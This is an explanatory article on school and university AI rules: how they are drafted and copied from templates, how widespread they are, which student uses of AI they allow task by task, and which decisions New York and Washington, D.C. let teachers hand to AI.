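# What school AI rules reveal about public intuitions on delegation and trust

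## What are school AI rules, and can they be read as public opinion?

School AI rules are written rules on the use of artificial intelligence in education, issued by teachers, schools, districts, universities and education ministries. Most concern generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. The rules began to appear after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and students started using it for homework. Oregon published the first guidance from an American state in August 2023. Three years later, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico (K-12 means kindergarten to the end of high school).

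These rules are written by teachers, deans, school board members and state officials, few of whom work on AI. They had to decide which work a machine may do and put their decisions in writing, so the rules are a large record of what ordinary institutions allow. Whether the rules also reflect public opinion is harder to tell, because a good deal happens between someone holding an opinion and an institution adopting a rule.

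### Who adopts what

The narrowest rule covers a single assignment. For example, a teacher tells a class that they may brainstorm with a chatbot but must write the essay themselves. A syllabus sets the rules for a whole course, and at a university the instructor usually writes it. School administrators maintain the handbook or code of conduct. The district is the level above them, and it runs the public schools of a town or county under a board.

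The form of a district's AI rules affects who has to approve them. The Oregon Department of Education's *Developing Policy and Protocols for the use of Generative AI* (2025) advises districts to ask first whether they need a new policy, since a policy may require a board vote, while guidance only clarifies how existing policies apply and generally doesn't need a vote. Prothero and Vilcarino (2025), in *How School Districts Are Crafting AI Policy on the Fly*, describe one district with a formal policy and one without. Tucson, Arizona, has a short policy that its board must update and vote on every year, plus longer guidelines that staff can change more easily. Arlington, Virginia, instead has a framework on the district website that several staff members can edit without further approval.

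State education departments mostly issue guidance too. It does not bind districts, but Memon and colleagues point out that organizations often comply with such documents because they anticipate enforcement. A few legislatures have imposed requirements. By October 2025 Ohio and Tennessee required every district to have a comprehensive AI policy, and a 2026 Utah law also requires local policies, for which the state board of education (USBE) has drafted sample language. The federal government mostly provides advice, support for training, and older privacy laws that apply to AI tools as they do to any other software.

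The upper layers tend to leave teachers to decide which uses of AI are acceptable. Ohio's model policy has teachers spell out acceptable uses in their syllabi and assignment instructions, and EdSurge's *Study* found that nearly half of 122 districts and schools similarly deferred to the teacher. *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gathered 694 policy documents from 101 highly ranked American universities and found some version of "check with your instructor" at all 101. The median university had six documents from four different offices, so a student who wants to know the rule may have to read several documents and then ask the instructor.

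### Delegation, trust, folk norms and legitimacy

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. A student delegates a task by having a chatbot write a lab report, and a teacher delegates a decision by letting software settle a grade. TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, a template that many American schools and states have drawn on, rules out the second by keeping teachers responsible for the grade even when AI helps with the marking.

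Trust means relying on a person, institution or system without checking every act, and feeling wronged or let down if it fails. A teacher who marks an essay written at home, with no record of how the student wrote it, is trusting the student. Klein (2024), in *Need an AI Policy for Your Schools?*, describes an approach closer to inspection. A science teacher in the Peninsula district in Washington state expects every student to use AI, and is suspicious of work that arrives without a link to the chatbot conversation.

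A folk norm is a view of what is acceptable shared by people who are not AI specialists. One example, much older than chatbots, is that students should not hand in somebody else's work as their own. Many AI rules are attempts to work out what this norm now implies.

A rule-maker has descriptive legitimacy if people accept its authority, and normative legitimacy if they have good reason to accept it. If a district bans chatbots and families simply comply, the district has descriptive legitimacy, but it may still lack normative legitimacy if the board gave no reasons and no parent had a chance to object. A board can also have normative legitimacy without the descriptive kind, as when parents revolt against a rule that it adopted fairly and could defend.

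### The gap between a rule and an opinion

A school AI rule shows what its authors were willing to sign, but they may have signed because they agreed with every line or because a lawyer recommended the wording and a deadline was near. One way to check whether a clause reflects local opinion is to ask whether it would have been different if that opinion had been different. A ban on pasting students' academic records into a chatbot, for example, is about as likely in a district where parents worry about privacy as in one where they don't, because federal law protects the records in both. Finding that ban should therefore barely change an estimate of what parents think. A limit that no law required and no template suggested would change the estimate more.

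Survey results also show that the people who oversee the drafting of school AI rules see AI differently from the people who live under them. The research organization RAND surveyed more than 16,000 students, parents, teachers, principals and district leaders, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026) reports that 61% of parents and 55% of high school students in the survey thought more AI use could harm students' critical thinking, compared with 22% of district leaders. A policy that accurately reflected the leaders' view on this point would badly misrepresent the parents' view.

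A comparison of state guidance by Memon and colleagues gives no support to the idea that such guidance directly reflects state opinion. If guidance followed local concerns, states with different populations and politics should emphasize different things, but mostly they do not. States with more rural residents, more English learners or more students with disabilities were no more likely to mention those groups, and no topic showed a statistically significant partisan difference. The exception was Native communities, where the median Native enrollment was 10.3% in states whose guidance mentions them and 0.4% in the rest. The comparison is only a rough test, because it records only whether a document mentions a topic, it can detect only large differences with 36 documents, and opinion about AI in schools may not divide along party lines.

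The credits point the same way. Teachers appear among the named contributors in 15 states and students in five. No state names parents, although 83% of the documents are partly addressed to families. (Sixteen of the 36 name no contributor groups at all, so some parents may have taken part without credit.)

### Templates and consultants

Copying is probably the most important filter between public opinion and school AI rules. A New Jersey school board policy, *Acceptable Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), lists "Policy Alert 234" in its revision history, apparently the number of a bulletin that supplied the text. The board adopted the policy on March 17, 2025, three weeks after its first reading, with the instruction to the customer, "Select the options below", still in the text. The district ticked twelve of the thirteen numbered items that follow.

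The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) is a model policy that any district may adopt to satisfy the state's mandate. Its purpose statement has a blank for the district's name and states that the board "has created this policy", so a board that fills in the blank and changes nothing else will be claiming to have created a text that the state wrote. The state took its definition of artificial intelligence from the United States Code, of generative AI from the Ohio Administrative Code, and of an AI tool from a sample policy by the Ohio School Boards Association. The department's announcement, *Department releases model policy for artificial intelligence in education* (2026), credits feedback from educators, businesses, nonprofits and government leaders, but does not list parents.

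States copy as well. Of the 36 jurisdictions, 28 cite TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative launched with help from Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools. Wyoming's guidance reproduces TeachAI's template word for word, while West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues compared all the state documents with the template and found 6,239 overlapping ten-word phrases. This copying is not deceptive, since TeachAI offers the text for districts to adapt. TeachAI also warns that the text is "not a definitive model".

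Districts can also buy AI policies from private companies. Neola's *AI Policy Development Built for K–12 Education* offers school leaders "legally sound" AI policies. Its instructions to one client treat local drafting as the exception, classing any language the district writes itself, and any deletion outside the choices marked in the template, as "District-specific edits". School board associations supply members with ready-made text too. Ohio's does so, according to the Dayton Daily News, and the Minnesota School Boards Association (MSBA) pairs its model AI policy with a procedures manual that a consultancy wrote without charge.

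Consultants also work with districts one at a time. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year*, reports that one New York company, AI for Education, has helped more than 40 districts develop guidelines, including Chicago and Houston, the third and ninth largest in the country. Because the two cities had the same adviser, their guidebooks are weaker evidence of a shared view than if they had been developed independently. Chicago's guidebook has not settled opinion in the city, either. By August 2026, half of the school board candidates on the fall ballot had pledged to a parents' group that they would restrict AI further.

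Advocacy groups also write templates, and their emphases differ. NEA's *Sample School Board Policy on AI Issues* (2025), from the National Education Association, a teachers' union, opens with a commitment to innovative educational experiences and to preparing students for the future. Moms for Liberty's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, from a parental-rights group, lists parental rights and student privacy first among its purposes. A board that chose one over the other would signal its priorities to the public, even if it copied the template word for word.

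### Mandates, lawyers and a chatbot

A legal mandate weakens the inference further. Before Ohio's deadline of July 1, 2026, a district with an AI policy had at least decided that it wanted one. Since then, having a policy shows only that an Ohio district obeyed the law. The easiest way to comply is to adopt the model policy. According to *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the law firm KJK, doing so makes a district compliant but does not by itself make it safe.

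Legal caution shapes the content too. Of the 36 state documents, 35 cover data privacy. Memon and colleagues suggest that this is because relevant laws already exist. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which governs student records, is cited by 29 jurisdictions, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by 27. F3 Law (2026), another firm, also lists both statutes in the references for its sample school board policy. Newer harms get less attention. Half of the state documents mention deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and 22% mention AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Parents may well worry about companions as much as about records. The difference in coverage fits the availability of statutes better than any known difference in public concern, though the age of the documents also plays a part, since most of those that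 mention the newer harms were published or changed in 2026.

The Peninsula district used ChatGPT to draft its guidance in 2023. Kris Hagel, its head of digital learning, highlighted the passages he thought important in a 75-page federal report, added a few other documents and asked the chatbot for a rough draft of principles and beliefs. He then gave it four samples of his own writing and had it redo the draft in his voice. Staff and teachers who already worked with AI were the first to comment on the result, and the district then published it and invited anyone to respond. Hagel's advice to other districts was to "just steal ours". TeachAI, which has circulated Peninsula's guidance as an example, also credits ChatGPT in a footnote to the definition of generative AI in its own template.

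Peninsula wrote the document at the request of teachers, who wanted protection in case a parent complained or a principal disliked what they were doing. A permissive rule written because teachers expected disagreement is evidence that some local people would have objected to the practice, though someone reading only the text would conclude nearly the opposite.

### How many schools have a rule

Reading the rules as public opinion also requires accounting for the schools that have none. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, a RAND report by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, provides a baseline for the 2023–24 school year. For *Emerging Patterns of GenAI Use in K-12 Science and Mathematics Education* (2025), Esbenshade, Sarkar and colleagues asked mathematics and science teachers about their districts. The newest national figure for written policies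 comes from *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), a survey of principals by Campos and Singleton. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman for the polling firm Gallup, covers guidance on teachers' own use. *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026) is a survey by OSSE, Washington, D.C.'s equivalent of a state education department. An LEA, or local education agency, is a district or a charter school organization.

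| Source | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | 2023–24 | Principals | 18% report any AI guidance |
| Esbenshade and colleagues | Spring 2025 | 979 mathematics and science teachers | 48% no guidelines; 42% informal or in development; 5% formal |
| RAND, in eSchool News | 2025 | Principals | 45% report a school or district policy |
| Prothero and Vilcarino | Summer 2025 | Teachers, principals, district leaders | Nearly half report no policy |
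| Campos and Singleton | Dec 2025–Feb 2026 | 1,254 principals | 58% report no written policy on generative AI |
| Ash and Senseman | Feb–Mar 2026 | 2,069 teachers, on their own AI use | 34% no guidance; 48% informal only; 18% formal |
| OSSE | Feb 2026 | 39 of 69 LEAs in Washington, D.C. | 45% have written rules for staff; 34% for students |

The share of schools with AI rules has risen since 2023, but the later figures do not form a trend because the survey questions differ. A principal might count a paragraph in the district's technology policy as "a policy on AI" and still say that the school has no written policy on generative AI. Between two-fifths and half of American schools probably had a written rule by early 2026, and Ohio's deadline has likely raised the share since. Teachers report formal rules much less often than principals do, and some of that gap must come from policies that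 school boards adopted but that never reached classrooms.

A school without a written rule may still have a norm. Of the principals whom Campos and Singleton surveyed, 48% said they actively encourage student use within rules and 46% said they discourage it without a ban, so nearly all had a position. Schools with written rules are also an unrepresentative sample. In 2023–24, 13% of principals in the poorest schools reported guidance, against 25% in the least poor. Campos and Singleton built an index of how far schools have organized themselves around AI, with written policy as one of its seven parts, and found lower scores in schools with more disadvantaged students and in charter and private schools. District size accounted for about a third of the disadvantage gap among public schools. A collection of published policies therefore overrepresents large and better-off districts.

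### Which rules are better evidence

Independent authorship matters most when judging whether school AI rules reflect public opinion. Two districts that draft the same rule separately provide two observations, while two that bought the same template provide closer to one, though not exactly one, because each board could have refused it. Where a template offers choices, the board's choices are the informative part. Two details in the New Jersey board's document are more informative about that board than the rest of the text. The board left unticked an item that would have listed the schools, departments or grades where staff may permit student use. The thirteenth item, a flat ban on sharing confidential information, doesn't fit the grammar of its list and may be a local addition.

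Public comment makes school AI rules better evidence of public opinion if it is open and comes early enough to change the text. Tucson's guidelines came from a task force of more than 40 people that almost anyone could join, including community members and staff who were also parents. Hundreds of parents testified against New York City's March 2026 draft, and their testimony is far better evidence of opinion than the draft itself. People who testify are not a random sample, since they tend to be those who mind most. But parents in general don't seem content to leave the matter to others. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a July 2026 survey for IBM, found that 77% of parents wanted a hand in how schools teach their children about AI, and 20% reported clear guidance on it.

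Surviving revision is a further test of a clause, but only if someone had a real chance to remove it. Tucson's yearly vote provides that chance, but many rules never get one. Fewer than half of the state documents set a review cycle, and 72% have no version history, so an outsider often can't tell whether people keep defending a line or nobody has looked at it since 2024.

The weakest evidence of public opinion comes from clauses that the law requires, policies adopted unchanged to meet a deadline, and preambles about preparing students for the future, which require nothing of the schools that write them. It is also easy to read too much into clauses that pass the decision to someone else. The 101 universities all tell students to "check with your instructor," so they agree about who decides, but they could still disagree completely about what the instructor should say.

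Rules in syllabi and assignment sheets are easier to attribute to an individual, since the person who writes them usually has to enforce them. University instructors are experts in their subjects but mostly not in AI. When a historian forbids AI summaries of the reading, the ban combines an expert view of what history students need to practise with a lay view of what the software does, and only the lay view is a folk norm about AI. Some syllabi also contain shared wording. Arlington, for example, gives its high school teachers standard language on AI to paste in.

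## Which uses of AI may students make?

Whether American college students may use AI depends mostly on the task and the instructor. The largest collection of evidence comes from *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026), which used a language model to analyze 31,692 course syllabi from 2021 to 2025 at a public university in Texas. Instructors who mention drafting usually forbid using AI for it, while those who mention proofreading usually don't.

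### Task by task at a Texas university

Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) gives the share of policies that ban AI for each kind of task, counting only the policies that mention that task.

| Task | Share of policies banning AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning and problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding and technical work | 20% |
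| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

Coding the syllabi by hand would have taken about 3,000 hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026), a companion paper on the same university, explains how GPT-4.1-mini extracts the coursework from a syllabus. The model lists what students must do as pairs of a verb and an object, such as "write essay" or "code simulation". It skips administrative chores and abstract course goals, and it counts a two-page essay and a five-page essay as one writing task. Classifying an AI policy also requires judging whether a sentence about drafting, for example, permits AI, forbids it or attaches a condition.

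The university is a good place to look for instructors' own views. Texas law requires public universities to post undergraduate syllabi online, so the collection does not depend on which instructors chose to publish theirs. The university also issued no mandate on students' use of AI, so instructors were free to write their own rules, though some probably borrowed wording from colleagues.

The percentages don't cover all courses, because some courses have no AI policy and a policy can leave out any of the four tasks. The companion paper follows 319 courses that enrolled more than 20 students every autumn, and 63% of them had an AI policy in 2025. Instructors are also more likely to mention tasks their own courses involve, so the figure for coding presumably reflects the views of people who teach it. It might be higher if historians had written the policies on coding instead.

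Whether students may use AI on a draft also depends on whether the work counts as revising or editing. Revising belongs to a category with a 79% ban rate and editing to one with 17%, yet a student who asks a chatbot to make a paragraph clearer is arguably doing both. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025), a comparison of organizations' AI guidelines, found that universities elsewhere commonly suggest AI for checking grammar, spelling and references, and often consider this the safest use. This advice still doesn't define when correcting a sentence becomes rewriting it.

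The low figure for coding may hide a difference between the rules for beginners and those for advanced students. *Editrail* (2026), which studies a tool that shows instructors how students used AI while programming, also reports instructors' course policies. In introductory courses, eight instructors prohibited AI entirely, twelve allowed it with restrictions, and none allowed it without limits. In advanced courses, no instructor reported a prohibition, and students could use AI if they disclosed it. Applied and specialized courses were the most open, generally allowing AI except in particular assessments.

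Policies at the Texas university have loosened since 2023. Academic integrity was the main theme of 63% of course materials on AI in spring 2023 and 49% by autumn 2025. Over the same period, calls for students to attribute their AI use rose from 1% of syllabi to 29%, and descriptions of AI as a learning tool grew from almost nothing to 11%. Some instructors have added assignments in which they expect students to use AI, and Chirikov found a "not insignificant" number of courses that treat it as a tool for the whole course, including exams.

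Chirikov told Times Higher Education that outright bans tend not to persist, possibly because they are hard to enforce. The trend fits that explanation, but it could also arise without anyone changing their mind, if instructors who wrote their first AI policy in 2025 were more permissive than those who rushed to write one in early 2023. The rise in attribution requirements is also weaker evidence of permission than it looks, since an instructor can require attribution for one minor use and forbid everything else.

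The arts and humanities are the exception to the trend, because restrictive policies there did not ease. *‘On our own’* (2026), a smaller survey of Berkeley course policies by the student newspaper The Daily Californian, found a similar split. Every humanities class prohibited AI, although almost 60% of all classes in the sample allowed some use. The only two that encouraged it were upper-division engineering classes.

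The amount of writing in humanities courses can't fully explain the exception, even though drafting is the task with the highest ban rate. Chirikov's companion paper finds that writing tasks are most prevalent in the humanities and the social sciences, and policies in the social sciences did ease. Humanities instructors may see writing differently from colleagues who assign just as much of it.

Even after the loosening, many courses still forbid AI by default. Riley's *The AI Policy Patchwork* covers 2,719 syllabi with AI policies, collected by DormWay, the company Riley founded. Almost four in five either prohibited AI or required prior authorization. The sample is not representative, and because the figure includes courses where students may well get permission if they ask, it is compatible with a slow move away from bans.

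### Nine rules at 101 universities

Mehreen and colleagues collected 694 documents from offices including provosts, teaching centers, IT services and academic departments. They left out syllabi, which record individual instructors' decisions. Two researchers read 150 of the documents, identified nine recurring rules and marked 432 examples. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then searched the whole collection for the same rules.

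The table gives the number of universities with at least one document stating each rule, along with questions that the wording leaves open.

| Rule | Universities (of 101) | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Check with your instructor before using AI | 101 | What the instructor should allow, and what applies if the instructor has said nothing |
| You are accountable for inaccurate, biased or unethical AI output | 98 | Which uses are acceptable in the first place |
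| Disclose any use of AI in your work | 96 | How much detail to give, and whether disclosure can lower the grade |
| Submit only your own work | 93 | Whether an essay is still your own if AI suggested the idea |
| Never give AI tools sensitive or confidential information | 92 | Whether lecture slides or a classmate's draft count as confidential |
| Do not use AI to generate content | 91 | Whether an outline or a corrected sentence counts as content |
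| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 | Where a permitted purpose, such as brainstorming, ends |
| Unacceptable use brings academic penalties | 87 | What is unacceptable, and what would prove it |
| Passing off AI content as your own is academic dishonesty | 77 | How much AI help makes a text no longer yours |

Only some of these rules restrict what students may do with AI. The accountability rule applies even where students may use AI freely, so a student loses marks if a chatbot gets the date of a treaty wrong. The confidentiality rule covers what students type into the tool, however they use the answer. A disclosure rule permits some AI use on condition that the user reports it, but doesn't by itself make unreported use misconduct. That may help explain why 96 universities have a disclosure rule somewhere, while 77 describe it as dishonest to pass off AI content as one's own.

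Different offices also stress different rules. Among universities whose IT services issued guidance, 97% included a confidentiality rule in that guidance. Among those whose academic integrity offices issued guidance, 74% included a warning about penalties. Mehreen and colleagues suggest that each office approaches AI according to its existing job. A student who reads only the IT page might conclude that the main danger is leaking data.

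The counts are fairly reliable for the passages the agents found. One researcher checked 342 of the labels and confirmed 331. The check did not cover passages the agents missed, so the table may omit rules that a few universities state. The highly ranked universities in the sample may also have more staff to write guidance than other colleges do.

Of the 101 universities, 91 have a text that forbids generating content with AI and 91 have a text that permits specified uses, so at least 81 have both. A university can have both without contradicting itself if one department bans AI and another allows it, or if a general ban comes with exceptions. Sample syllabus statements probably also explain much of the overlap. The researchers included templates, and some of the quoted rules are plainly written for an instructor to paste in, such as one that makes students "obtain permission from me". If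 a teaching center offers both a strict statement and a permissive one, its university counts toward both totals, even if no instructor has used either. The first total therefore doesn't show that 91 universities prohibit AI.

Institutions differ on what a student may do when the instructor has said nothing about AI, which is the biggest gap in the rule about asking the instructor. *Silent on Code?* (2026), a comparison of 13 Canadian polytechnics and 14 research universities, found that eight polytechnics and four universities prohibit AI use by default unless the instructor permits it. McGill University tells its members to make no default assumption. The University of Chicago Department of History's *Departmental Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* treats a syllabus without an AI statement as a ban on any use of generative AI in the class.

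Since July 2026, instructors at the University of Minnesota have had to include a clear statement on AI in every syllabus, according to the university's *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes*. They can still choose whether to allow or prohibit it. This should spare students some guessing, but the rules may still differ between courses.

### The AI Assessment Scale

The AI Assessment Scale has five levels, and a teacher picks the one that suits each assessment, whereas a rule for a whole course has to cover exams, essays and group projects at once. Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024) published the current version in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, replacing one from earlier that year. They meant it partly to help teachers and students talk openly about appropriate use.

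At Level 1, No AI, students must not use AI at any point in the assessment and must demonstrate their core skills and knowledge. A supervised history exam is one example. *AI Friction Scale* (Beckwith, 2025), a companion guide for students, calls this level "high friction" and explains that it shows what a student can produce without help. Students who struggle even to begin the task alone should talk to the instructor.

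At level 2, AI Planning, students may use AI to plan, research and develop ideas. The work they hand in should show how they developed and refined those ideas. A student could ask a chatbot for five arguments about the causes of a war, choose one, and write the essay without further help.

At Level 3, AI Collaboration, students may have AI draft passages, suggest improvements or comment on their work, but they must critically evaluate and modify what it produces. The same history student could ask for a draft paragraph on trade policy, check it against the sources and rewrite the parts that are wrong or weak.

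At level 4, Full AI, students may use AI for any part of the task, either as they choose or as the teacher directs. The teacher then assesses how well students direct the tool and judge the results. For example, a teacher might ask for a museum exhibition plan too large for one student to produce in a week without AI.

At Level 5, AI Exploration, students use AI creatively to solve problems or find new approaches, and may design the task with their teacher. For example, a class might work out how to use AI to compare thousands of digitized letters, without the teacher knowing in advance whether the method will work. Students may use AI in every part of the work at both Levels 4 and 5, so the two levels differ mainly in purpose.

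Institutions use the scale as a rulebook. The University of Stirling in Scotland introduced it for all modules in 2025/26, after two faculties had tried it for a year (University of Stirling, *AI Assessment Scale*). It was too late to approve new assessments for the autumn semester, so staff chose levels for existing ones. According to Furze's *The AI Assessment Scale*, hundreds of institutions use the scale. Studiosity (2026), a company that sells study support to universities, has built it into its platform.

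Researchers can also use the scale to compare policies written without it. In *From AI Policy to Assessment Design*, Avci (2026) sorted 18 syllabi from education courses by their level on the scale. The syllabi varied a lot. Many stressed academic integrity, while fewer deliberately built AI into the assessments. Eighteen syllabi from one field are too few to generalize from, but the emphasis on integrity matches what Chirikov found in Texas.

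Instructors in the Texas results often ban AI for drafting but seldom for proofreading, so banning the first while allowing the second is likely to be a common policy. No level of the current scale matches it. Level 2 allows help with ideas but does not list proofreading, and level 3 allows both proofreading and drafting. The first version came closer, with a separate level for AI-assisted editing. In *Updating the AI Assessment Scale*, Furze gives changes in the technology as one reason for the revision, and an editing-only level is hard to define when editing tools also write new text. Teachers who want to allow proofreading but not drafting still have to add that rule themselves.

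### One essay under three institutions' rules

Suppose a student has to write an essay on why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. The work has seven steps: choosing a topic within the question, searching for sources, outlining, drafting, revising, proofreading and preparing the citations.

If the syllabus for a history course at Chicago doesn't mention AI, students may not use it at any of the seven steps. The instructor can change this with a sentence in the syllabus.

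In 2026, the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, adopted a more detailed policy that would cover this essay in a legal history seminar. Bruff quotes its central rule in *Making sense of school-wide AI policies*. The rule prohibits using AI to help with "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing" any work for credit. According to Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026), students may still use AI for limited research purposes, and professors may authorize more in courses designed to teach AI fluency.

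At Stirling, the answer would depend on which level the history staff had chosen. The table compares Berkeley's rule with levels 2 and 3 of the scale.

| Step | Berkeley Law | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a topic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Searching for sources | Limited research use | Yes | Yes |
| Outlining | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting | No | No | Yes, if the student evaluates and changes the result |
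| Revising | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Proofreading | No | Not a listed use | Yes, as part of refining the work |
| Preparing citations | Not named; formatting may count as editing | Finding sources is research; formatting is not listed | Probably, as part of refining the work |

The student might begin by asking a chatbot which aspects of abolition would make a good essay. Berkeley bans help with conceptualizing, so the student may not ask this, even if they then discard every suggestion. Level 2 allows the question, but the essay should show what the student did with the answer. If the chatbot suggests slave resistance in the Caribbean as a neglected cause of abolition, the student would have to develop that into their own argument.

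Searching is harder to separate from choosing a topic than the policies imply. A chatbot asked for books on abolition will usually add a line on what each one argues. From those lines, a Berkeley student might learn that historians disagree about the economic motives for abolition. The student has then done some research, which the exception may cover, but also got help with conceptualizing, which the rule forbids. The professor would need to explain what counts as limited research.

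The American Historical Association declined to give directives for every use of AI in the classroom, citing how fast the technology changes and how much local conditions differ. Instead, its *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025), developed by a committee that began work in 2023, includes an example policy table for history courses.

The Society for Science, which runs research competitions for school students, adapted that guidance for its entrants. Its *AI Usage Chart* never allows them to ask AI for a starter bibliography. The chart may therefore be stricter about searching for sources than a law school policy that the Daily Journal calls one of the most restrictive in the country. Policies can't always be ranked by overall strictness, because one that is stricter on most steps can be more permissive on another.

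Level 2 and Berkeley differ most sharply on the outline. Under level 2 the student may ask AI to put the economic, religious and political causes in a sensible order, since that is planning. Yet the order of the causes can be most of the argument in an essay like this. The University of Chicago Department of History counts making historical arguments as something students learn by doing it themselves. An instructor who agreed might reasonably worry more about an AI outline than about an AI-corrected paragraph, but the scale ranks them in the opposite order.

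Students have to write the paragraphs themselves at level 2, but at level 3 they may start from an AI draft on the parliamentary debates of 1806 and 1807. Handing in that draft untouched would break the condition to evaluate and modify it, though the condition doesn't specify how much has to change. A student who checks every claim, finds them all correct and keeps the paragraph as it is has evaluated the draft but not modified it.

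The Berkeley rule forbids using AI to help with revision, which is broader than a ban on AI-written text. It would seem to bar a student from asking a chatbot which paragraph is weakest, even if the student then fixes the paragraph alone. Level 3 allows that question, and level 2 doesn't list it. One of the nine rules forbids only AI-generated content, and a student under that rule could argue that criticism of an essay is not content in the essay.

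Berkeley's rule forbids students from using AI to edit, even to correct commas, whereas most of the Texas policies that mention AI proofreading allow it. The rule also bans translating with AI, which could matter even more to some students. A student who works out a difficult point in Spanish may not use AI to put it into English, even though the argument is entirely the student's own.

For the last step, the citations, the Society for Science lets students use AI to fix the structure or formatting of a bibliography without crediting it, but they must verify that every citation is valid. They may not ask AI for citations to back up claims they have already made. The student writing the abolition essay could paste in a list of books and have AI put it into the required style. Asking AI to find a book that supports a sentence about sugar prices would break the rule, even if the book exists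 and supports it.

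## Which decisions may teachers and schools hand to AI?

Teachers may generally use AI to prepare their work, but not to make important decisions about individual students. New York City Public Schools (2026), the largest school district in the United States, set out this rule in March 2026. Its "traffic light" framework sorts uses of AI into green (approved), yellow (use with caution) and red (forbidden). Other American districts draw a similar line but disagree about grading. European Union law allows many of the uses that New York forbids, but sets conditions on them.

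### New York's traffic-light scheme

The table condenses the list in BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers*, from a Brooklyn news site.

| Color | Uses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Planning lessons; organizing and summarizing non-sensitive information; drafting communications; scheduling; translating non-critical messages; professional learning | A person reviews communications before they go out; an unreviewed translation carries a disclaimer |
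| Yellow | Finding patterns in student data; translating critical messages; adapting materials for bilingual students and students with disabilities; students' own research and creative projects | Educators interpret the data; a qualified linguist approves critical translations; qualified staff check adapted materials; teachers guide students |
| Red | Grading; discipline; placement, promotion and graduation; special education plans; counseling; behavior monitoring | Qualified people do this work |

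The red list also bars anyone from selling student data or training AI models on it, regardless of whether a person or an AI makes the decisions.

The color depends on the stakes as well as on what the software does. AI may translate a notice about a bake sale, and if nobody can review the translation, the school only has to add a disclaimer. A letter about a child's suspension would presumably count as critical, so a linguist would have to edit and approve the translation, even if the same program translated both.

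The school system has to approve AI tools before schools use them, but approval is little evidence that a tool works well. According to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*, the ten-step review covers data privacy but does not test for bias or classroom effectiveness. Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Educators and Staff* likewise warns that a tool in its approved catalog may not meet the district's standards for bias or output quality. So a teacher who asks an approved tool which students are falling behind cannot be sure it will pick the right ones.

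Two of the red entries are less absolute than their color implies. The entry on grading adds that "AI-generated data is advisory only", which would be unnecessary if AI had no part in assessment. The entry on course paths lets educators, leaders and students override "any algorithmic pathway", so an algorithm may apparently suggest one. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, in *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026), calls the directives on placement contradictory and asks how anyone could override a decision without knowing that AI had made it.

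The coalition also objects that most uses are yellow, which leaves them to teachers' judgment. BK Reader lists only four yellow headings, compared with seven green and seven red, but one of the four covers almost anything a student might do with AI.

In September 2026 the city changed its rules for students but kept the limits on staff. It imposed a one-year moratorium on students' own use of generative AI up to eighth grade and restricted that use in high schools. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) reports that teachers may still use AI for planning and operational tasks, and that the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said their guidelines were unchanged. The 2026–27 policy from New York City Public Schools again rules out AI for grading, behavior monitoring, placement, promotion and graduation. It no longer names discipline, but its ban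 on using AI for "other decisions about students" must cover suspensions. The section on staff omits the line about advisory data, so read on its own, it bans AI from grading outright.

### Preparation and judgment

Most of the scheme follows from the principle that AI may help a teacher prepare, but a person has to make the judgments about a particular child. A teacher planning a unit on fractions can ask AI for ten activities and throw away eight. If one of the remaining two is dull, the class has lost half an hour. Making a student repeat a grade affects that child for years, and the family will want to talk to someone who can explain the decision and change it.

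Special education plans show how the principle applies when the work is mostly writing. Drafting is usually green, but the wording of these plans determines what services a child gets, such as thirty minutes of speech therapy twice a week. The yellow category lets AI adapt materials for students with disabilities, subject to review. AI may therefore simplify a worksheet, but it may not decide that a student needs a simplified one.

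Counseling fits the principle less well, since a chatbot could comfort a student without deciding anything about them. New York's objection seems to be that this kind of care should come from a person. In *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model*, Gould (2026) quotes Samuels calling the relationship between teachers and students "the most sacred thing we have". Behavior monitoring also fits poorly, because software that watches children all day may be objectionable even if nobody acts on its reports.

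The principle is hardest to apply to student data. Suppose software assesses everyone in a year and lists the twenty students most likely to fail algebra, and a teacher decides what to do about each student on the list. New York requires educators to interpret such findings with knowledge of each student. That protects the listed students from a careless response, but it does less for students left off the list, whom no teacher reviewed.

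### May AI suggest a grade?

Washington, D.C.'s model policy for staff uses the same colors but puts grading in a different one. OSSE (2026) published the policy in September, and districts and charter schools there may adopt or change it.

| Use | New York City | D.C. model policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | Green | Green |
| Student discipline | Red | Red |
| Grading student work | Red | Yellow |
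| Special education plans | Red | Drafting yellow; eligibility red |
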